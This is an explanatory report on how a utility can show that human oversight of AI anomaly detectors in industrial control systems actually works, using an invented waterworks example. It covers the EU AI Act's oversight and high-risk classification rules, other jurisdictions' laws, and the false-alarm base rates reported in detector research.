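# Proving that human oversight of AI in industrial control systems works

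## What has to be proved, and where the AI sits in a plant

Power stations, waterworks, refineries and factories run on industrial control systems (ICS), which are the controllers, networks and operator screens that keep a physical process within its limits. ICS are the main kind of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. OT also includes systems that control building ventilation and door access. Engineers have used statistical models in ICS for many years. Plant owners now also add machine learning, mostly to detect problems, but sometimes to suggest or carry out a response.

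Lawmakers and security agencies generally want people to oversee AI in industrial control systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. A utility can easily name an operator in a procedure, but that does not show that the operator would notice a wrong output in time and respond correctly. Proving this requires evidence about the particular crew, detector and process.

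This example uses a waterworks with invented numbers. A pump doses a treatment chemical into the water. An anomaly detector (software that learns normal behaviour from data and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it) scores the process once a minute and sends its alarms to the operator, who runs the process from the control room. About once a year the dosing goes wrong. Without intervention, unsafe water leaves the plant 20 minutes after the fault starts; engineers call that interval the process safety time. The detector therefore produces about 525,600 scores a year, of which only about 20 fall between the start of a fault and the harm.

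### Controllers, screens and safety systems

The basic unit of control is a loop. As the US standards institute NIST describes it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve or pump adjusts the process. At the waterworks, the loop measures the concentration of the chemical and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats the cycle every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process. People choose the set point and monitor the loop, but they take no part in the individual corrections.

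Supervisory systems sit above the loops. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) gathers readings from scattered sites, such as pumping stations and pipelines, and lets an operator send commands to all of them from one control centre. A distributed control system (DCS) does a similar job within a single site, such as a refinery or a water treatment works. In both, the operator monitors the process and changes set points through a human-machine interface, a set of screens that show current and past values. Much of what an operator knows during a fault comes from those screens, and an attacker can exploit that. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes false information sent to operators to disguise an attacker's changes.

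Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, and designers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls doesn't disable it. However, some modern products let the two systems communicate. According to NIST, safety instrumented systems are typically used in chemical, refining and nuclear processes. A plant without one presumably depends more on its operators.

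The same guide calls human oversight and control "essential" in most safety-critical operations, but it also says that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which is why automatic controllers exist. Putting AI into a plant reopens the question of which decisions need human oversight and which should be left to automatic control.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe the layers of a plant with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the physical equipment (level 0) up to the company's business networks (levels 4 and 5). NIST recommends the model as one way to divide a network into segments. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI goes.

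| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | A source of data for training models and spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models inside the controller, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
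| 3: site-wide supervisory | Archives of process data, production management | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office IT, company-wide analysis | Language models and AI agents for workflow; threat detection across plant and office data |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

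The level also affects what kind of oversight is possible. A model inside a PLC can act within one cycle of the loop, and if that cycle lasts a fraction of a second, nobody can approve its decisions one by one. A model at level 2 shows its result on a screen to someone who, at the waterworks, has minutes to respond. A model at level 3 or above may never act on the process directly, but its advice can affect what the operator expects to see or which pump the maintenance team leaves in service.

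### Four uses of AI and the person's part in each

In the waterworks case, the AI detects process anomalies. It flags an odd combination of readings, such as a steady flow of water with a falling concentration of chemical. The operator then compares other instruments, asks for a sample, and decides whether the fault lies in the process, the sensor or the detector. The AI changes nothing in the plant itself, but it can still do harm by missing a fault when the operator has come to rely on it, or by raising a false alarm that leads the operator to shut off dosing that was working properly.

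A network intrusion detector monitors traffic between machines instead of physical measurements. It might flag a computer that has never before sent commands to the dosing PLC. The person who investigates is often a security analyst, who may know little about water treatment and have no authority to stop a pump. The analyst then has to alert the operator before anyone can protect the process. If an intruder has tampered with the readings, the operator's screens will look normal.

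When the AI recommends a response, such as switching to the standby pump, the operator approves or rejects it. Nothing happens without approval, so the fault continues if the operator is absent or overloaded. CISA suggests handling the advice of such "passive" systems through the plant's existing change-management process. That process suits a maintenance recommendation that can wait for weeks, but it seems too slow for a dosing fault.

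When AI acts automatically, the operator can either veto an action beforehand or review it afterwards. With a veto, the system announces what it will do and proceeds unless someone objects. Later review can prevent further harm, but not harm the action has already caused. CISA urges caution with such automation because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them", and recommends using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to decide when to bring a person back in.

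All of these arrangements are called "oversight", but investigating, approving, vetoing and reviewing fail in different ways. Even with evidence that operators investigate alarms well, an owner knows little about whether they would use a 30-second veto.

### What effective oversight means

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, provides the most usable definition. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Effectiveness is measured by the outcome, a "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system's operation.

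"Lowers" needs a comparison, and the right one depends on what the overseer is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, people take control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they override the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, so that the pair does better than either alone. If the waterworks claims handover, it has to show that operators can run the dosing when the detector is out of action. If it claims error detection, it has to compare its results with those of a plant that simply obeys the detector. If it claims synergy, it also has to compare them with the results of operators who have no detector, and this may show that operators do better without the AI.

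Oversight also happens on more than one timescale. In real-time oversight, the operator handles individual outputs as they appear. Systemic oversight covers many outputs together, as when an engineer notices over several months that the detector has drifted and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A plant could be strong on one kind and weak on another. For example, monthly reviews of alarm logs come too late to stop water that leaves the plant 20 minutes after a fault.

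Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to four domains, of which air traffic control is the most similar to a plant control room. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while staff decide what to do, and controllers continuously receive AI predictions of trajectories and collisions. Accepting or overriding a prediction is itself an act of oversight. Plant operators are in the same position, because the person who responds to the detector's alarms as a user is also supposed to notice when the detector is wrong. Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor among the likely points of failure in air traffic control. These exercises document how oversight should work but do not measure how well any overseer performed.

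### Four conditions for the person

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight in terms of the person overseeing the system instead of the outcome. It holds that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met.

Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. An operator lacks it if they can only watch the detector's screen, or if they have only a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it. This knowledge can be incomplete. For example, an operator may know enough to close the outlet without knowing why the dose is falling.

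Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep destroys it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Monitoring a plant with one dosing fault a year may be such a job. The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the person to want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave a wrong output alone. An operator has a stronger reason to hesitate when a shutdown would cut off a town's supply.

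Too little time can undermine more than one of these conditions. An operator with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not have time to understand it, and would then lack epistemic access. If the override is available only for an instant, the operator also lacks causal power.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. This limits what their four conditions can prove. We can judge whether a crew's knowledge is "sufficient" mainly by its results, and a crew might appear to satisfy all four conditions and still miss half the faults. The conditions are better suited to diagnosing why a crew failed a test, because they help to distinguish a broken button from a confusing screen, an exhausted operator or a production target that discourages caution.

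### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A plant owner who says that people oversee the AI may mean that a person is assigned to the task, that the person could intervene, or that the person's intervention reduces harm. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, so each needs its own evidence.

Staff rotas, job descriptions and training records can prove that a person is assigned to oversight, but very little else. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. The EDPS is writing about decisions that affect individuals, but the same reasoning applies to industrial control systems. In a small example from *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues,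 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found that ineffective and frustrating. Although they had all been assigned to oversee the AI, one of the needs they named afterwards was a clear understanding of their own role.

The owner has to demonstrate on the equipment that the person could intervene. This means checking that the stop command stops the pump, that the screens display the readings that would expose a false alarm or a missed fault, that the night-shift operator has the authority to shut off supply without a telephone call, and that the whole sequence fits into 20 minutes. An engineer can do most of this with inspections and timed trials, without waiting for a real fault. Good results still show only what an operator can do once they know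 that something is wrong.

Oversight is effective, by definition, only if intervention reduces harm, and only observed performance can support the claim that it does. Someone has to record how often crews catch faults and AI errors, how often they respond correctly and in time, and how often they make matters worse by interfering with a healthy process. Operating history will rarely provide enough evidence. Suppose the waterworks has three dosing faults in three years and the operators catch all of them. A crew that catches only half of all faults would still have that record one time in eight. The alternative is to deliberately introduce faults or AI errors in a test, called seeded faults, and count the same outcomes.

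Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar choice for auditors between a checklist and an empirical test. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether overseers have received adequate training and been told about their tendency to trust AI too much, and whether a stop button exists. This is cheap but risks assuming that oversight works. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while auditors measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. This takes money and expertise, the results may not transfer to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

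Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. This seems the wrong trigger for a plant. The waterworks would clearly pass such a checklist because it has a trained operator and a stop button, so nobody would run the test that could reveal a crew missing half the faults.

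## Which AI systems the law requires people to oversee effectively

In the EU, a utility must ensure effective human oversight of its AI only if the system counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act then divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. At the waterworks, the provider is the company that sells the anomaly detector, and the deployer is the waterworks itself. A utility that builds a detector for its own use is both provider and deployer.

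### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The provider's duty comes from Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text, including the amendments of July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because the requirement is that effective oversight be possible, a detector could meet it before any operator has received an alarm.

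Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse might include an operator taking the absence of an alarm from the detector as proof that the dose is right.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a display of the readings behind each alarm. The provider can also specify measures for the utility to carry out, such as checking a second instrument before anyone shuts off the dosing.

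Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
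- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Most of these abilities correspond to two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, namely sufficient knowledge of the situation and the power to change it. The list does not address operators who are exhausted or who expect trouble for cutting off a town's supply. The stop button is of little use with a detector that only raises alarms, because stopping the detector removes a warning and leaves the dosing fault in place.

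Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it does not cover a waterworks. It usually requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That minimum of two people is the only number in Article 14, which does not specify how many errors they must catch.

### The utility's duties, and the missing measure

Article 26 requires the utility to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The utility must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the utility controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative, which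 at the waterworks would mean looking after the sensors. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Otherwise the utility may organise its staff as it likes.

Article 26 requires the utility to assign someone to oversight, and Article 14 requires that this person be able to intervene. Reducing harm appears only as an aim, and neither article specifies how many wrong outputs the overseer should catch or how quickly, or how many mistaken interventions are tolerable.

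Article 9 comes closest to requiring a measurement of oversight. Before sale, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. A provider could therefore measure how often operators catch the detector's errors. But the provider chooses the metric and the threshold, and tests the product before the waterworks' night-shift operators use it. Article 27 also exempts infrastructure from the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which other public services must describe how they carry out human oversight.

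### When the duties begin

None of this binds utilities yet. The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

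The Act will apply to a high-risk system that entered service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A waterworks that puts an anomaly detector into service in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never have to comply, but if it did so a few weeks later, it would have to comply from the first day. Anomaly detectors need retraining as a plant changes, and it is unclear from the article whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

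Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Towns own many waterworks, so whether a utility must meet this deadline may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

### How a utility's AI becomes high-risk

AI systems usually fall under the oversight requirement through Annex III, a list of uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Its entry on infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this entry as also requiring the user to be a designated "critical entity".

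The list of sectors leaves out much of industry, including refineries, chemical works and ordinary factories. The European Commission also reads the energy entries as excluding oil, hydrogen and the nuclear side of nuclear power stations. AI in such plants can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must assess before sale.

Under the amended Act, a safety component is a part intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or a part whose failure endangers them. The Commission's draft lists six functions that qualify in infrastructure, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, detecting worn parts, limiting harm once it has begun, and supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify. Anyone applying the test should also consider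 whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

The dosing detector fits the first of these functions fairly well, since the Commission's example is an AI system "detecting abnormal behaviour in the critical infrastructure operation". However, the draft ties safety functions to the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, and a wrong dose can make people ill without damaging any pipes. The Commission presumably means to include contamination, since it classes AI that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk.

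EU governments designate critical entities under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The same AI system falls outside this category if the utility using it has not been designated, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A small town's waterworks could use the same detector as a city's and have no duty under the Act to make oversight effective, even though its water would be just as unsafe after 20 minutes.

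The condition is also awkward for providers, who must classify a product before selling it and may not know which customers are designated. The European Commission replies that a designated utility can demand compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status.

All of this could still change. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. That draft predates the July amendment, which added to the rules on safety components. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appeared to be available in early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

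### Why cybersecurity tools fall outside

The AI Act's preamble distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components, and the European Commission concludes that AI used solely for cybersecurity cannot be high-risk under the infrastructure entry. The Commission's examples include decoy systems that attract attackers and tools that detect unauthorised access. A network intrusion detector at the waterworks would normally fall outside the entry too, even if it is used to detect unauthorised commands to the dosing pump's controller.

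The distinction makes sense for a tool that protects customer passwords, but less so in a plant, where an attacker who changes the dose causes the same harm as a broken pump. The word "solely" narrows the exclusion somewhat, so it doesn't cover a product that looks for faults in the process as well as intruders on the network. The Commission would also assess linked AI modules by their combined purpose. But a utility that buys a separate product for each task may have a legal duty to effectively oversee only the one that looks for faults.

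The draft is also inconsistent about protection against attackers. It says that parts designed only to prevent damage caused by third parties are not "safety components". Yet it classes as high-risk the cameras, radar and drone control systems that guard an electricity site's perimeter, even though their main purpose is surely to keep third parties out.

### Four electricity examples

The draft's electricity chapter contains the examples closest to the waterworks case. The draft separates the high-risk examples from the others, but the European Commission's web page lists them all together under the heading "Use cases classified as high-risk", so a reader could easily take all of them to be high-risk.

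| AI system | What people do with the output | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions | Decide on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
| Detects and analyses anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Check the anomalies; use them, for example, to improve future operation | No | It enriches the operator's decisions and lacks a direct safety function |
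| Warns a control centre of impending outages or incidents | Take precautions, such as switching loads | No | It is one precaution among several, is not essential and does not act by itself |
| Monitors grid communication networks for cyber threats | Security staff investigate possible intrusions | No | It serves only cybersecurity and runs independently of the systems that control the grid |

The cybersecurity exclusion keeps the network monitor out of the high-risk category. The other three detect something unusual in the grid and report it to a person, but only the one that supports decisions on critical functions is high-risk. A provider could describe the dosing detector in nearly the same words as any of these three.

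The provider's description matters a great deal because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as stated in manuals, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission does not let a provider disclaim high-risk use in the small print while promoting it elsewhere, but this rule would not cover a provider who consistently describes a detector as something that "enriches" the operator's decisions.

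### Does the operator's check remove the duty to make it effective?

These examples suggest a circular result. If an operator's check is a reason to class a detector as not high-risk, the law no longer requires that check to be effective, so nobody has to show that it works.

Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission rejects this reasoning, writing that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it does not change what the system is for. The Act makes oversight mandatory once a system is high-risk, and a provider cannot avoid that category simply by requiring a person to be involved.

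The example of the operator-checked detector is hard to reconcile with that principle. The stated grounds are that an operator checks the anomalies and that the system enriches the decision. But the detector in the high-risk example also supports human decisions. Article 14 highlights automation bias in systems that give people information or recommendations, so lawmakers evidently expected some high-risk AI to only inform people.

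The operator-checked detector may be meant for later analysis, since the draft mentions future improvements as a use of its output. If nobody relies on the detector during a fault, the classification seems right. It would then be justified by when the output is used, and the operator's check should not be listed as a reason.

The Commission has a better argument for the outage warnings. It argues that other safeguards remain, the grid can run safely without the AI, and the AI takes no action itself. The Commission adds in the draft that even a false warning causes no outage, but this does not address faults that a detector misses.

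The Commission does consider missed warnings in another example. It classes AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk because, if the AI failed, people might not detect an impending collapse in time. Yet it also describes the system as an addition and says the bridge can be managed without it. It's difficult to see why an additional warning system should be high-risk on a bridge but not in a grid control centre.

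Whether the Commission's rationale holds at the waterworks depends on what else would stop the unsafe water. Suppose a separate instrument measures the chemical and automatically closes the outlet when the concentration leaves the safe range. The outlet then closes even if the detector misses a fault and the operator notices nothing, so the rationale holds and extensive proof of human oversight would add little safety.

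Now suppose that the only other safeguards are the operator's screens and a laboratory sample the next morning. The sample comes too late, so the operator is the only safeguard left within the 20 minutes, and the detector's silence has just given the operator reason to think nothing is wrong. Classing the detector as harmless because a person checks it would mean relying on that person without evidence. Nor is it harmless because the AI can't control the pump, since the harm comes from nobody intervening.

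The argument therefore succeeds against the draft's explanation of the operator-checked detector, and against the outage example wherever the "other safeguards" are mainly the same operator. It is weaker against the Act itself, because under the July amendment AI qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The final guidelines could count a missed alarm as such a failure.

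Until then, a wrong classification may be hard to spot. The Act exempts Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, but a provider that uses this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. McCann FitzGerald expect the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the plant does more than the exemption allows. But a provider that decides its detector isn't a safety component doesn't need the exemption, so it apparently has nothing to register. A cautious utility could ask what would happen if the detector failed to flag a real fault. If the outcome would depend on the operator, the utility should require the provider by contract to meet Article 14, however the provider classifies the detector.

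### Laws outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists energy supply and drinking water among the fields where AI can count as "high-impact". Businesses that provide such AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. Like EU law, the Act itself sets no standard of performance that those people must meet.

California's SB 833 would have been stricter about approval. The text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. If the agency's own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", periodic review would have replaced it. The same staff would have assessed the AI every year and identified any changes needed in its oversight, but the bill set no standard for how well the overseers had to perform.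 It covered only state agencies, so it would not have applied to a city or private waterworks.

The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The last action recorded in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026) was on 13 August 2026, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, a step that normally ends a bill's chances for the session.

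Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires a deployer whose AI wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must consider recognised guidance. A detector that only raises alarms probably does not count as controlling infrastructure, so the requirement would not apply to it.

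The original version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) would have required deployers to annually review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, a policy tracker's analysis, reports that legislators also removed a duty to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". An inspector could have checked that ability with a timed trial at the plant, whereas the enacted law requires only a written policy.

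## What the detector sends to the operator: false alarms and alarm load

The operator at the waterworks sees the detector's output only as alarms, so any proof of oversight has to start with how many alarms arrive and how many are real. A detector can do well in a published test and still send a control room hundreds of false alarms for every fault.

### From readings to an alarm

Most detectors of this kind learn only from normal operation, because plants have plenty of normal data and very few recorded attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, built several in the usual way. A neural network takes the last 50 readings from every sensor and actuator and predicts the next value of each. The software then averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual readings into a single score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds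 a threshold. Some detectors reconstruct the current readings instead of predicting the next ones, but the later steps are the same.

At the waterworks, the model learns what chemical concentration normally goes with a given flow and pump speed. When the pump delivers less chemical than its speed implies, the measured concentration falls below the prediction and the error grows. The score reflects only how unusual the readings are, because nothing in the model represents a dosing fault or unsafe water. A harmless change, such as drawing water from a different reservoir, may therefore score as high as a fault.

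Averaging can also hide a single bad reading. Suppose 50 readings normally differ from their predicted values by about one unit each, which gives an average squared error of 1. If one reading is instead off by five units, the average rises only to about 1.5. In one attack that Fung and colleagues examined, the attacker falsified a chemical sensor's reading. The error on that sensor was too small to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, once the rest of the process had reacted.

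Engineers usually set the threshold using normal data that the model didn't train on. If 99.9% of normal scores fall below the threshold, the false alarm rate should be 0.1%. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector misses small faults and catches others later. Fung and colleagues used the 99.95th percentile for their neural networks. Two simpler statistical detectors caught very few anomalies at that level, so the researchers lowered their threshold to the 99.5th percentile, which allows ten times as many false alarms.

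### One true alarm in 585

Suppose the waterworks sets the detector's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Almost all of the year's 525,600 scores describe normal operation, so about 526 of them cause false alarms. If the detector catches the year's one dosing fault with probability 0.9, the operator can expect 0.9 true alarms that year, or about one in every 585 alarms.

This is mainly because the base rate is low. A detector that caught every fault would only improve the figure to one in 527. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7 in a million for half the alarms to be true.

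The calculation counts every false minute as a separate alarm, as if each normal minute had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm regardless of the minute before. In a real process, successive scores tend to be similar because a disturbance such as a filter wash lasts several minutes. There would still be about 526 false minutes a year, but they would come in clusters. If the average cluster lasts ten minutes and the software shows each cluster as one alarm, the operator gets about 53 false alarms a year, or about one a week.

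| False alarm rate | False alarms a year, each minute counted | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms a year, in ten-minute groups | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,256 | 1 in 5,841 | 526 | 1 in 585 |
| 0.1% | 526 | 1 in 585 | 53 | 1 in 59 |
| 0.01% | 53 | 1 in 59 | 5 | 1 in 7 |

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of faults at every threshold, which is too generous to the strictest one.

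Assuming independence would also overstate the chance of catching a fault. If the 20 scores between the start of a fault and the harm were independent, an 11% chance of an alarm each minute would catch 90% of faults. But a fault that the model can't distinguish from normal operation in the first minute may look just as normal in the fifteenth. The 0.9 probability therefore has to be measured in tests on whole faults.

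Grouping can also hide a real fault that starts during a false alarm, because the fault joins the existing group and the operator gets no new alarm. This would be rare with false alarms in 0.1% of minutes, but not with a detector that is in alarm for most of the day.

### Results from the test plants

Researchers mostly test detectors on recordings from three testbeds. SWaT is a working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore, with 51 sensors and actuators. WADI is a water-distribution system that can receive water from SWaT. HAI combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. Each dataset includes a recording of normal operation for training and a test recording in which researchers attacked the system.

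False alarm rates in these tests can be far higher than intended. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a common scoring method to the outputs of five detectors. On SWaT, each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the normal training data. Four of the five then flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal measurements in the test recording. The other, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. At the waterworks, a detector with a 78% false alarm rate would be in alarm for about 19 hours a day.

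The readings had moved away from the training data even when nobody was attacking the plant, though Shi and colleagues could not identify the physical cause. HAI was more stable, but a threshold intended to flag 0.5% of normal measurements still flagged 2.19%, while detecting 72% of attack measurements. With one score a minute, that rate would produce about 32 false alarms a day. A scoring rule closer to the detector's original one flagged only 0.51% of normal measurements, but it detected just 38% of attack measurements.

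One remedy is to keep updating the data that define "normal". Shi and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a detector scored a random attack measurement higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 15 combinations of detector and testbed, the average was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with them. Updating helped on some recordings and hurt on others, partly because it can cause a detector to treat attack data as normal, as happened with a ten-hour attack on SWaT. The average rose to 0.809 when they updated only the detectors that a check for drift had flagged, but that check used the whole recording, which a plant does not have during operation.

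Their updates used a 12-hour window that ended an hour before the present. With that delay, a dosing fault that causes harm after 20 minutes would not enter the reference soon enough to be masked, but sensor drift over several weeks could be masked.

### Why published scores say little about a control room

Attacks are far more common in the test recordings than faults are in a plant. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives the share of anomalous measurements as 12.1% in SWaT, 5.8% in WADI and 4.0% in HAI. At the waterworks, the 20 minutes of fault make up about 0.004% of the year. If a detector flagged 90% of anomalous measurements and 0.1% of normal ones, about 99% of its flags would be correct on SWaT, but only about 3% would be correct at the waterworks, counting each flagged minute as one flag.

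Some researchers make attacks even more common in their test data. The WADI test set in *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) has 162,824 attack samples and 109,092 normal ones, so a detector that flagged every sample would be right 60% of the time.

The choice of normal test data can also make a detector look better. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) takes the normal part of its SWaT test set from the end of the normal recording, because it treats the attack recording as one continuous attack period. That avoids mislabelling the plant's recovery between attacks but leaves out much of the drift that produced the 78% false alarm rate.

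Point adjustment inflates scores more directly, by counting a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. A single flag during SWaT's ten-hour attack would count as ten hours of correct detection. At the waterworks, an alarm in the nineteenth minute would receive full credit, although the operator would have almost no time to act on it. Shi and colleagues do not use point adjustment, and neither does *PhaseNet++* (2026), which describes a detector tested on SWaT.

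The labels also cause problems. They mark when an attack starts and ends, but a detector that uses recent readings still has attack data in its input just after the attack ends. An alarm then may count as false even though the plant has not yet recovered. Some labelled attacks also hardly change the readings. According to Fung and colleagues, the smallest manipulation in SWaT moved a reading by 0.06 standard deviations, well within its normal variation.

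These problems make old headline scores poor evidence. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) noted that researchers had reported detection performance above 99% for industrial intrusion detectors, some of them trained on examples of attacks. When it tested such detectors on attacks left out of their training, they did not generalise well enough to catch those attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that detectors' rankings changed substantially with the metric, the tuning and the evaluation protocol.

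A utility can measure the false alarm rate itself, much more easily than the detection rate. If the waterworks runs the detector for a month and logs the alarms without showing them to operators, it gets about 43,000 scores, almost all from normal operation. At the promised rate of 0.1%, about 43 of them should be above the threshold. If there are 900, the supplier's figure does not hold at this plant. One month can't cover every season, so the utility would need to repeat the count.

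### What operators say about the alarms

Practitioners' main difficulty seems to come after detection. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people who work on protecting such systems. AI detectors were not in common use, and the interviewees often struggled to diagnose alarms. Barriers to adopting AI included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The paper recommends interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model behaves. A month of logged alarms would fit well with such a pilot.

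As part of its 2024 work on explanations, the same team surveyed seven people who had operated or secured control systems, four of whom had used machine-learning detectors. Three complained of excessive false alarms, which led to "wild goose chases". Two said alarms came with too little data or context to trace the cause. A survey of seven people is too small to show how common these problems are, but the complaints are what we would expect from the base-rate calculation.

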